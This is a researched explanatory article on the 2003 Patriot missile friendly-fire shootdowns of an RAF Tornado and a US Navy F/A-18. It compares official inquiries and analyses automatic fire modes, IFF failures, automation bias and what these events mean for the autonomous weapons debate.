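# The 2003 Patriot missile fratricides as evidence in the autonomous weapons debate

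## How does a Patriot battery decide to fire, and what happened in the two shootdowns?

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado GR4A, serial number ZG710, returning to Kuwait. Its pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and its navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams, died. Eleven days later a Patriot battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The military term for killing one's own side or an ally is fratricide, more commonly called friendly fire.

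The shootdowns have long been cited in the debate over autonomous weapons, which the US Defense Department defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the policy analyst Paul Scharre (2016) treated the shootdowns as an example of how complex machines fail. The research organisation CNA (2018) listed the second as an example of fallible human judgment. Such arguments involve two separate claims: that autonomous weapons already exist, and that a human operator is a weak safeguard. The first depends on what Patriot can do by itself, and the second on what people did while in charge of it. Assessing either claim requires an accurate account of the two nights, but the public accounts disagree.

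### From radar echo to launch

A Patriot battery (or fire unit) has one radar, a control station, a set of launchers and a crew. The control station is a compartment on the back of a truck, where two soldiers sit side by side at their screens. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), written by a television reporter who was embedded with a Patriot unit for part of the war, describes their work. The assistant in the left seat uses a joystick to "hook" a target and start identifying it. The tactical control officer in the right seat is in charge of the engagement. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority above it can grant or refuse permission to fire.

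John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, described the steps from detection to launch in *Patriot Wars* (2017). When the radar detects something, the software opens a track, which is a record of one object the radar appears to be following. The software then classifies the track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself. The operators add what they know from outside the system, check the track against their rules of engagement, and decide whether to fire. They can still abort the missile in flight.

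Part of the identification is done with IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The two versions that matter here are Mode 4, which is encrypted, and Mode 1, which is not.

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises it, which is known as having a human "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires at a qualifying track unless an operator stops it, which puts the human "on the loop". According to Hawley, the engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic-missile system of the 1970s designed to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among many other aircraft, and its automatic mode gives the crew few chances to intervene. The Army used it anyway against ballistic missiles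 because they arrive too fast for a person to manage each step.

A third setting, on the launchers, is easy to overlook. A launcher on standby cannot fire, whatever mode the battery is in, until it is set to "ready."

In 2003 the Army assigned Patriot to defend against tactical ballistic missiles (short-range missiles on a ballistic path), according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Patriot had no assigned air defence role, only a right to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Over 30 days, the coalition's roughly 60 fire units in the theatre engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over and around them. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported that April that no Iraqi aircraft flew. Patriot crews therefore had no assigned reason to shoot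 at aircraft. In both shootdowns the jet appeared on the screen as a missile, and the crew did not think it was firing at an aircraft.

Some crews had warning that this could happen. Before the invasion, Riggs watched operators in Kuwait struggle with false tracks, which don't correspond to any real object. Once, the symbol for an incoming ballistic missile appeared on the screens in the battalion's operations centre, and an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

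### The Tornado

The fullest official account of the first loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's board of inquiry. It places the shootdown at 2348 GMT on 22 March, which was 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait, so other accounts use either date. Scharre gives 24 March, which doesn't match the date in either time zone.

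ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados returning from a mission over Iraq. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 IFF before the engines started and found it working, and on the way home the navigator confirmed that the IFF switches were in the right position. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF interrogation during the mission. It concluded that the equipment had failed, most likely through a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The crew, unaware of the failure, followed the published heights and speeds for a return to Ali Al Salem air base, and the pilot began to descend.

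As the Tornado descended, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew of a battery near the border were watching for ballistic missiles. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Their screen then showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The battery sent a Mode 4 identification query and got no reply. It could not query in Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft were using, because it did not have the codes loaded. The crew launched, and the missile struck the Tornado at 17,938 feet.

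The unanswered IFF query was weaker evidence than it looked. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) sets the events in the air and on the ground side by side and places the IFF query after the classification, as though it were a separate check. But the Ministry of Defence also listed the lack of an IFF reply among the criteria the software uses to classify a track, and the board thought a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. The Cove, an Australian Army professional site, says the battery "re-interrogated" the track. If that is right, the same transponder failure was counted against the Tornado twice, first in the classification and again when the repeated query went unanswered.

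Sources differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence put it at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gave less than ten seconds. The Cove gives three minutes from classification to destruction, but repeats the one-minute figure for the decision itself. The difference matters because the RAF board believed that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited for its flight path to change. The crew would have had some time to wait if they had a minute, but almost none if they had only ten seconds.

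The one-minute figure is better supported, because the RAF board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. Hawley's figure comes up in passing in a sentence about ballistic missiles, and the software did not classify the Tornado as one. The press reports add little precision. *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (The Times, 2004) puts the aircraft 16 miles, or one minute's flying time, from the battery. That implies a speed of 960 miles an hour, which is well above the speed of sound and unlikely for an aircraft coming in to land. *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (BBC News, 2006), a report on the inquest, gives the same 16 miles as the distance to the air base.

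The accounts also differ over the battery's firing mode. Scharre wrote that it was in a semi-autonomous mode, in which a human had to approve each engagement, and that the operator accepted the wrong identification. The Ministry of Defence did not name a mode but wrote that the crew launched the missile. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, likewise found that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense".

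However, the Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". Hawley traced both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and wrote that a change made after the Tornado's loss allowed batteries to "remain" in it. Neither was specifically describing the battery that shot down the Tornado that night. Hawley also mentions a "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that a crew could let the system fire by itself at ballistic missiles and still approve other shots by hand. If so, the accounts may not conflict. A person most likely fired on the Tornado.

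Another version probably comes from confusion over a word. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew were "operating autonomously", and explained that they lacked proper links to headquarters. FlightGlobal (2004) reported this as "autonomous mode", which a reader could easily take for a setting on the weapon.

### An F-16 shoots back

On 24 March, a Patriot radar south of Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired a radar-seeking missile that disabled the radar. Nobody was hurt. The Los Angeles Times reported that the battery had been preparing to shoot. The Air Force maintained that the pilot did not know the radar was American, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war. Another F-16 pilot said that Patriot crews had been locking on to them regularly, and that there was now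 one radar fewer to do it.

The Times reported that Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground forces during the war. The anti-radiation missile that hit a Patriot radar came from an American jet.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, according to Hawley. This was apparently meant to ensure that someone took a second look before anything fired. The human check was now the order to take the launchers off standby.

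On the night of 2 April two F/A-18s were returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk past Karbala, some 50 miles from Baghdad, where Patriots were covering the Army's advance. (A user-edited entry in the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003* has the loss at 00:45 local time on 3 April. On the clock that the RAF used for the Tornado, that would still be 2 April.)

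Central Command released a summary of its investigation 20 months later. As The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported it, one battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was the missile's target, so the reports reinforced one another.

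Riggs, who had left the unit by then and relied on Army sources, identified the second battery as Echo Battery. By his account, the crew's screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on their own position, and the symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking the same object. It did not look like the false tracks the crew had learned to distrust. An officer in the command centre ordered Echo to ready its launchers. The crew could have opened a display of flight data to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but two missiles had launched before anyone checked.

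NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that Navy officials told White's father his son had radioed about two white flashes in his night-vision equipment and tried to evade the missiles. They reached him in under ten seconds. The screens in the control station showed a ballistic missile as destroyed, and the crew were euphoric.

Press accounts of Central Command's summary leave it unclear whether a person or the system fired. In the Post's paraphrase, the command centre "ordered that two missiles be launched", which sounds like a human decision to shoot. NBC News quoted the summary directly as saying that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", and two missiles were launched. Central Command added that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining that status.

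According to Hawley's account, the battalion's tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready" on 2 April, meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and a qualifying track was already on the screen, so the first launcher to reach ready status fired. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it in the rush. Riggs had reported much the same in early 2004, saying that the order "cocked the gun" for an automated launch. Both accounts agree with the quoted wording of the order, and the Post's paraphrase appears to be the exception.

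Accounts differ on what the battery was firing at when it shot down White's F/A-18. Central Command held that the operators had mistaken the jet for a missile, and Hawley wrote in 2007 that it had been "misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile". By 2017 Hawley had a different explanation, that electromagnetic interference had created a false track. Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. In this later account, the seeker found no ballistic missile and found White's jet instead.

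Hawley states this as fact, and it would explain how a radar could confuse a jet with something much faster, which Central Command did not address. Riggs's reporting counts against it, though. Two aircraft were in the air that night, and the command centre's screens showed two objects, one with a missile symbol and one marked unknown, so there was no extra track that could have been a ghost. The unknown object was apparently the other F/A-18. A little later, the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, showed it as a ballistic missile too. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but they had more time than Echo's, used it to check the flight data, and held fire.

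A plain misclassification seems somewhat more likely than a false track, but the question may never be settled. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working. The Defense Science Board, which had access to investigators' briefings, wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

### The Air Force takes back the trigger

According to Riggs, the day after White's death Echo Battery's screen showed 15 tracks labelled as ballistic missiles at once, while the crew were out of contact with the command centre. They had the authority to fire in that situation, but they no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

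That authority did not last. Trench Art describes commanders barring crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic modes and telling pilots to use the unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. Hawley describes a much broader restriction, under which the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing after the second shootdown, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved the shot. A ban on automatic mode would still have left crews free to fire at whatever the software labelled a missile, as the crew that shot down the Tornado apparently did. The Air Force's rule removed that discretion too. But a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission, and Hawley thought the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the arrangement was not tested. Patriot did not launch again during the invasion, and in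 2017 the Air Force still had to approve every shot.

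## What did the official reviews blame?

British and American officials investigated the shootdowns for different reasons, and their findings partly reflect this. The RAF wanted to know why it had lost an aircraft, while the Defense Science Board was looking for lessons for the next version of Patriot.

| Review | Task | What became public | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF Board of Inquiry | Explain the loss of the Tornado | Summary, May 2004 | Eight contributory factors, five of them about Patriot |
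| US Central Command | Investigate each shootdown | News release on the Tornado, May 2004; summary on the F/A-18, December 2004 | Transponder failure (Tornado); batteries and command centre misled one another (F/A-18) |
| Army board of inquiry | Investigate both for the Army | Passages that Hawley quoted from classified reports | Poor training and too much faith in technology; a reprimand for one officer |
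| Defense Science Board | Draw lessons for Patriot and its successor | Summary, January 2005 | Three shortfalls, starting with IFF |

### The RAF board's eight factors

The RAF board worked in parallel with US Army investigators and shared evidence with them. The immediate cause was clearly the Patriot missile that destroyed the aircraft, so most of the Ministry of Defence summary covers contributing factors.

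The board first faulted the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. It thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The rules of engagement then let the crew fire in self-defence at anything the software classified as an anti-radiation missile. Because the crew had followed these rules, the board faulted the rules themselves. It also faulted the firing doctrine and training, which taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but the training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraq's own weapons or on recognising false alarms.

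The next factor was "autonomous Patriot battery operation", meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. Army air defenders describe operation as centralised, decentralised or autonomous, depending on how much control a higher headquarters has over a unit. This is separate from whether the battery fires automatically, so a battery can be autonomous even when its soldiers approve every shot by hand.

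The missing communications equipment would have given the crew a wider picture of the airspace, and the board thought this would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Being without it may also have made it harder for the battery to obtain the Mode 1 codes, whose absence the board counted as a separate factor. The late shipment of the equipment may therefore have contributed to two of the eight factors.

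On the Tornado's side, the board blamed the failed IFF. Early rumours had blamed the airmen. Riggs wrote that Echo Battery was first told the dead crew were at fault, and that press accounts said they had forgotten to switch the IFF on. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated a report that the jet had missed the zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The board concluded that the navigator had not turned the IFF off, deliberately or by accident, and that the aircraft had followed the return procedures. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft had also logged no fault.

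The last two factors were the Tornado's routing and the instructions for flying without IFF. The return procedures were written without allowing for the positions of the Patriot batteries and the range of their missiles. Otherwise, the Tornado might have taken a different route. The board also called the IFF instructions misleading, but it's hard to see how they contributed, because the crew didn't know their IFF had failed and so had no reason to follow them.

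The published recommendations mostly cover what Britain could fix by itself: a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and better coordination of airspace. For Patriot, the board could only send its report to the American investigators and have British liaison officers follow up. So the remedies mainly addressed the smaller part of what the board had blamed. The junior defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament on 14 May 2004 that no single cause was to blame. He mentioned the IFF failure, the wide criteria and the rules of engagement, but not the training.

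### Central Command and the Army board

Central Command's conclusion on the Tornado was much shorter. According to the American Forces Press Service, officials blamed the transponder's failure for the misidentification and said the Patriot crew, believing they were defending themselves, had followed their procedures and rules. Investigators found no negligence, and nobody was facing charges or discipline.

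This is compatible with the RAF's account, because the RAF board also believed that a Mode 4 reply would have saved the aircraft. But transponders sometimes fail, and a failure is dangerous only if the software and the rules allow an aircraft that doesn't reply to be mistaken for a missile. Of the RAF's eight factors, Central Command's announcement mentioned only the one inside the British aircraft. Central Command cleared the Patriot crew because they had followed procedure, but the RAF board saw their compliance as a reason to fault the procedures.

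Central Command found that soldiers had broken launch procedures in the F/A-18 shootdown, but a spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". The summary did not explain the misidentification. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* describes an earlier official history in which the Army command in charge of the Patriots complained of "cluttered cyberspace", meaning that all the electronic equipment on the battlefield was interfering with radars and radios. The command thought this could have contributed to the mistaken shot at the American jet. Hawley later gave the same explanation.

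The Army's board of inquiry was harsher on one individual. According to Hawley, it recommended that the battalion's tactical director, who had ordered the launchers to ready, receive a general's reprimand for not terminating the engagement. The board held that there was enough evidence at the time to abort the missiles after launch. Hawley called this an obvious case of hindsight bias, because the soldiers had done what the Army had trained them to do.

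The timing supports Hawley's argument, because the director had less than ten seconds after launch to check the flight data and abort. Blaming the director for the order itself would have been easier to defend, because the order released the missiles. Central Command's later statement suggests that the recommendation had no effect.

The Army board's other known findings concern wider problems than individual error. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) quotes its criticism of both developers and users for their "fascination with and blind faith in technology". The board also judged Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little training, and criticized that training for consisting of rote drills. If the Army had not taught its crews to question the system, it is odd to reprimand one officer for failing to do so within seconds.

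### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board's task force met from August 2003 to June 2004. It described its task as studying Patriot's performance in the war and judging whether the lessons could be applied to Patriot's further development and to MEADS, a planned successor. It heard from the Army, the Air Force, Central Command and Raytheon, among others. The full report is classified, but the board published a short summary that lists three shortfalls behind the fratricides.

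The first was Mode 4 IFF, which "performed very poorly". The Defense Science Board wrote that this was no great surprise after many training exercises, and that it was puzzled why nobody had found the resolve to fix it. According to an Army briefing that Government Executive reported on in July 2003, past tests had positively identified too few aircraft and there were "too many points of failure". In some exercises, so many radars had queried the aircraft that their transponders jammed. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise and made more simulated mistakes of this kind in April 2002, though not necessarily because of IFF. The board wanted Mode 4 fixed and safe corridors set aside for returning aircraft.

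IFF explains the Tornado better than the F/A-18, for which Central Command blamed no transponder.

The second shortfall was poor awareness across the whole air defence system, which included the Air Force's AWACS radar planes and the Navy's Aegis ships as well as Patriot. The board wrote that the communication links and the means of matching one sensor's tracks with another's were "simply not there", so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". People tended to assume that the systems routinely exchanged data and agreed on what each target was.

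This fits the isolated battery that shot down the Tornado. It fits the F/A-18 case less well, because the Patriot units there were in contact with each other, and that contact made them more confident in a shared mistake. Agreement between two radars of the same type, running the same software, is weak confirmation. A report from an AWACS plane would have been stronger evidence, and the board did ask for links between different kinds of sensor.

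The board turned to automation only after that. It found Patriot's "operating philosophy, protocols, displays, and software" a poor match for the war. The protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board considered this design suitable for heavy missile attacks, but Iraq's attacks were light. Its solution was more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training to make that possible.

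It still called missile defence, Patriot's assigned job, "a substantial success", with eight of nine missiles certainly intercepted and the ninth probably intercepted. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), issued on the day Central Command released its F/A-18 findings, counts all nine as destroyed. It describes the fratricides as "unfortunate incidents" and gives no cause for them.

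### How "largely automatic" became "too much autonomy"

When the summary appeared on the board's website in March 2005, SpaceNews reported that Patriots "were given too much autonomy" and that this likely played a role in the shootdowns. It then listed IFF and the missing data links as other factors. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) also moved automation to the front and paired it with a complaint that the military had deployed too many Patriots. The board's summary calls the deployment large, but not too large.

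Other readers identified a different cause. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, a blog post on the same summary, highlights the board's puzzlement over IFF and does not mention automation. Raytheon's spokesman told MIT Technology Review that two of the main shortfalls went beyond Patriot, which is true but also served Raytheon's interests. *Machine Failing* (2024), a scholarly article on military software accidents, also makes IFF central, but it attributes the problem to how Patriot interpreted the signals. This is doubtful for the Tornado, because the RAF board found that the battery's Mode 4 equipment was working and that the aircraft's was not.

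SpaceNews had some grounds for its version, since the board did call for more human control. The full report apparently put this more strongly than the summary. In an unclassified extract that Hawley reproduced in 2007, the board wanted Patriot to move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy "versus a fully automated philosophy".

"Too much autonomy" still gets the board's emphasis wrong. The board put automation third. Its recommendations tied the fratricides to IFF and situational awareness, and argued for operator control mainly as preparation for more complex wars, in which Patriot would face missiles and aircraft at once. The word "autonomy", which sounds like a flaw in the machine whatever the circumstances, never appears in the summary. "Largely automatic" describes how the Army had chosen to run the system, and the board objected that this choice suited a different war.

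The meaning of "autonomous" probably shifted in the same way with the Army's 2003 briefing. The Army urged that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units", and Government Executive took this as advice to run Patriot manually instead of on automatic. In the Army's usual vocabulary, it is advice not to leave a battery cut off from its battalion. Both are sensible precautions, but they would prevent different accidents. A data link would have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado to see nearby aircraft, but it would not have stopped the launch at the F/A-18, because the battalion itself gave the order to ready the launchers.

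### Eighteen per cent, or one in 20,000

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, and two of them (18%) were fratricides, a rate Hawley called unacceptable. *Machine Failing* puts the rate at 25%, or three out of 12, because it includes the F-16 incident. Patriot launched nothing at the F-16, so 18% is the better figure. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties, so the two losses amount to about one per 20,000 sorties.

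Both figures are correct. They differ so much because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Suppose there are F friendly flights and M enemy missiles, and that Patriot engages every missile and wrongly shoots at a small fraction e of the flights. The share of its engagements that are fratricides is then

eF / (eF + M).

With 41,000 friendly flights, nine missiles engaged and an error rate of one in 20,500 flights, friendly aircraft made up 2 / (2 + 9), or 18%, of engagements. Even a weapon that spared 99.995% of friendly flights could have this record, because there were more than 4,500 such flights for every missile engaged. Lowering the share to 5% in the same war would have required an error rate of about one in 87,000 flights, and lowering it to 1% would have required about one in 450,000.

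Suppose Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, with the same number of friendly flights and the same error rate. There would still have been two fratricides and three deaths, but the fratricides would have made up only 0.2% of engagements. The 18% therefore depends as much on how few missiles Iraq fired as on how well Patriot worked. Iraq did fire more than nine missiles, at least 23 according to the Army history that the Arms Control Association described, but there were still about 1,800 friendly flights for each of them.

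The Defense Science Board similarly argued that even a very improbable failure was likely to happen somewhere, because by its estimate Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. The same would be true if people made all the decisions. A crew that wrongly shot at one friendly flight in 20,500 would have the same 18% record as a computer that did so.

The one-in-20,000 figure is imprecise because it is based on only two events. If such losses are independent of one another, two in 41,000 sorties is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 6,000 and one in 170,000. Many of the sorties may also never have come within range of a Patriot, in which case the risk to those that did was higher.

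The 18% figure also counts only aircraft shot down, and the system made many more mistakes. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks, besides the near misses with friendly jets. Because the figure covers only tracks at which a battery fired, the chance that a missile symbol on a soldier's display was wrong was probably far above 18%.

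## Why did the crews trust the system, and was the problem fixed?

The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley, who had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told units not to use that mode, and Hawley's early studies supported the advice. He considered the software "brittle", meaning it handled clear cases but not unusual or ambiguous ones. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scud missiles. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, and outside scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped, but the Army was pleased with the system and kept using automatic mode.

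Hawley was working at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, and urged the people who developed Patriot and its training to be cautious. When he failed to persuade them, he set out his case in a paper, *The Human Side of Automation*, which summarised the research on how people work with automated systems. By his account, a technical specialist from the Army's inquiry read it twelve years later and told him it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

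That is hard to check because Hawley is the main source for what the 1992 text contained. The Army Research Laboratory published the paper only in 2005, and Hawley described the published version as a supporting report for his own inquiry into the shootdowns. He claims only that his field can predict the kinds of error an automated system will produce, not when or how often they will happen.

### The Patriot Vigilance inquiry

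In a 2004 email that reached Hawley, Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, asked, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

The inquiry that followed, the Patriot Vigilance project, took up most of that summer and autumn. Hawley and his colleagues read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed people around Fort Bliss who knew the system, and watched crews train and operate. Vane wanted to know how the air defence branch had got into a position where such incidents were almost inevitable, and did not want another reconstruction of the two nights. The team's answer was therefore broad and did not go through what each operator did. Because Vane's question assumed the incidents were almost inevitable, the team was also unlikely to conclude that bad luck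 played much of a part.

According to Hawley, Patriot's engineers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, but paid little attention to what that work involved, whether a person could do it, or how to train for it. Over 25 years, as Patriot gained more software, the operators' work changed from controlling the system by hand to supervising it, but the Army kept training and testing them much as before.

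Tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers kept looking for technical solutions, including more artificial intelligence, and never fully fixed the problem. The crews' training and their units' procedures did not incorporate the warnings either. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the software's mistakes, but it had never tested whether they could.

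The crews had also inherited confidence in the Patriot from the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley and the RAF board used nearly the same words to describe a culture of quick reactions and unquestioning trust in the system, but the two countries' investigators shared evidence, so their findings are probably not independent.

Drills did little to correct this trust. Units taught soldiers to fight air battles much as they taught them to set up the equipment. Soldiers repeated a routine until they had mastered it, then were tested on that routine. Crews who did well believed they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the battery control station and the battalion's command post, where they had to judge whether a track was real. Hawley added that after the Gulf War the Army had reduced both its crews' experience and the amount of training they got.

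Hawley says the outcome was automation bias, or unwarranted reliance on what an automated system reports or recommends. This fits the shootdowns better than Vane's word "vigilance", because the crews in 2003 saw the missile symbols and believed them, rather than missing something on the screen. More alert crews might have made the same mistake. Vane's "one minute of panic" is closer to what happened, because people who have been watching passively for hours must suddenly work out what is going on.

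But the crews did not trust the system completely. Echo Battery's crew had learned to distrust some false tracks, and Alpha Battery's officers, who had the same kind of training but more time, held fire on the other F/A-18. Hawley's explanation applies to every Patriot crew in the war, so it can explain why crews were prone to this mistake but not why one battery made it and another avoided it.

Some of Hawley's evidence comes from classified reports that outsiders cannot check, but he was willing to blame his own profession. During the project, an Army official asked how 20 years of human-factors work on Patriot had missed these problems. Hawley reviewed the old assessments and found that the specialists had concentrated on things like controls and display symbols. When tests did reveal human errors, people tended to dismiss them as training issues to fix later, and rarely fixed them.

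### Can anyone supervise such a system reliably?

Hawley wrote in 2017 that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A human check prevents a wrongful shot only if the human sometimes overrules the machine when it is wrong. Suppose the software labels a friendly jet as a missile with probability e, and the crew catches a fraction c of those errors. The probability of a wrongful shot is then

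e(1 − c).

If a crew approves everything, c is zero and semi-automatic mode is no safer than automatic. The law had long required human control of such weapons, but Hawley complained that officials would count a "warm body at the system's control station" as enough.

Training can raise c only if the crew has evidence to check the label against, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had very little. Better training might have taught them that an unanswered Mode 4 query proves little, or that Iraq was unlikely to be firing anti-radiation missiles. It could not have given them the missing reply, the Mode 1 codes or a proper link to headquarters.

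Hawley lost confidence in supervision over the years. After the 2004 inquiry, he and his colleagues recommended redesigning the automation and the chain of command so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, and developing crews with more expertise to make them. By 2017 Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this kind of work. He thought that in many respects it was unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. People can't stay alert for long when nothing unusual happens, and a system that is usually right encourages them to skip checks. Their skills also fade when the machine does most of the work. Simulators help, but it is difficult to train operators for the extreme situations in which they most need to step in.

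He nevertheless accepts automatic fire against a mass missile attack. If many ballistic missiles arrive together, people who approve each shot may be overwhelmed, and a crew that trusts the system too little could let missiles through. He objects to using automatic mode in a war like that of 2003, with few missiles and thousands of friendly flights. Commanders therefore have to recognise which situation they are in. They also have to remember which mode their batteries are in, which the tactical director apparently failed to do on 2 April.

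### Was the software built the wrong way?

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding puts more weight on decisions made long before the war. He argues that Raytheon developed Patriot's software by the "waterfall" method after winning a modernisation contract in 1985. Under this method, developers settle the requirements first, then design, build and test in sequence, so soldiers don't try the system until near the end, when it is expensive to change.

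One piece of evidence is an early Patriot control interface that Hawley tested. Hawley told Ding that an insect landing on it could change the settings, but that the Army had already spent the money and fielded it anyway. Ding also points to the 1991 war, when a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery failed to intercept the missile because a timing error had built up in its computer while it ran continuously. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

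Ding thinks that more contact with operators could have shown the developers in time that units needed to adapt the classification criteria to the local threat. That would have addressed the RAF board's complaint about the broad definition of an anti-radiation missile. He doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because the identification problems left them too little time and information to overrule the software. His second point is persuasive for the Tornado but less so for the F/A-18, because a director who knew what "ready" would do in automatic mode might not have given the order.

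Much of Ding's evidence on Patriot comes from Hawley, who also blames the waterfall method, so the two explanations overlap. The method also doesn't fully explain why a known fault lasted so long. The Army upgraded Patriot several times from 1988 onwards, and each upgrade was a chance to address classification errors already found in testing. Ding's example of a better approach is an Air Force team that repaired its flight-planning software within 12 hours during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. But planners notice immediately when such software stops loading, while a wrong label on a Patriot screen can look exactly like a right one.

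### What did the Army change?

The Army's boldest idea was to move the firing decision from the two soldiers in the truck to a new Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, where a larger team would have a better picture of the airspace. Hawley compared it to the combat information center of a Navy Aegis cruiser, where the crew directs the ship's weapons.

In 2006 the Army tested this arrangement together with new software designed to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq. Hawley's team watched the test unit prepare and was alarmed that soldiers were completing their training events without reaching the required performance. During the test, fratricides like those of 2003 were "still all-too-frequent", as were the lost or wrongly matched tracks that can cause them. The Army mostly ignored these human problems in its request to release the software.

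The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) was more positive about the same test in *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. It found that Patriot worked markedly better with other air defence systems than in 2002, but agreed that some tasks now required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. The Army had only one suitable simulator, so it could test only one battery at a time, and DOT&E was still asking for simulators that modelled IFF. The simulator tests could therefore hardly have recreated a jet with a failed transponder, or two batteries misleading each other.

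Training remained a problem in later versions. After the next upgrade, DOT&E wrote that Patriot's complexity "has exceeded the current operator capabilities and training." In a test that ended in January 2013, it again found the training inadequate for complex engagements. The Army had made matters worse by transferring many of the test unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy. DOT&E repeated the criticism in 2017, although Patriot hit all five targets in its flight tests. In 2018 it reported that the shortfalls continued and that the latest upgrade had created new problems in how people worked with the system.

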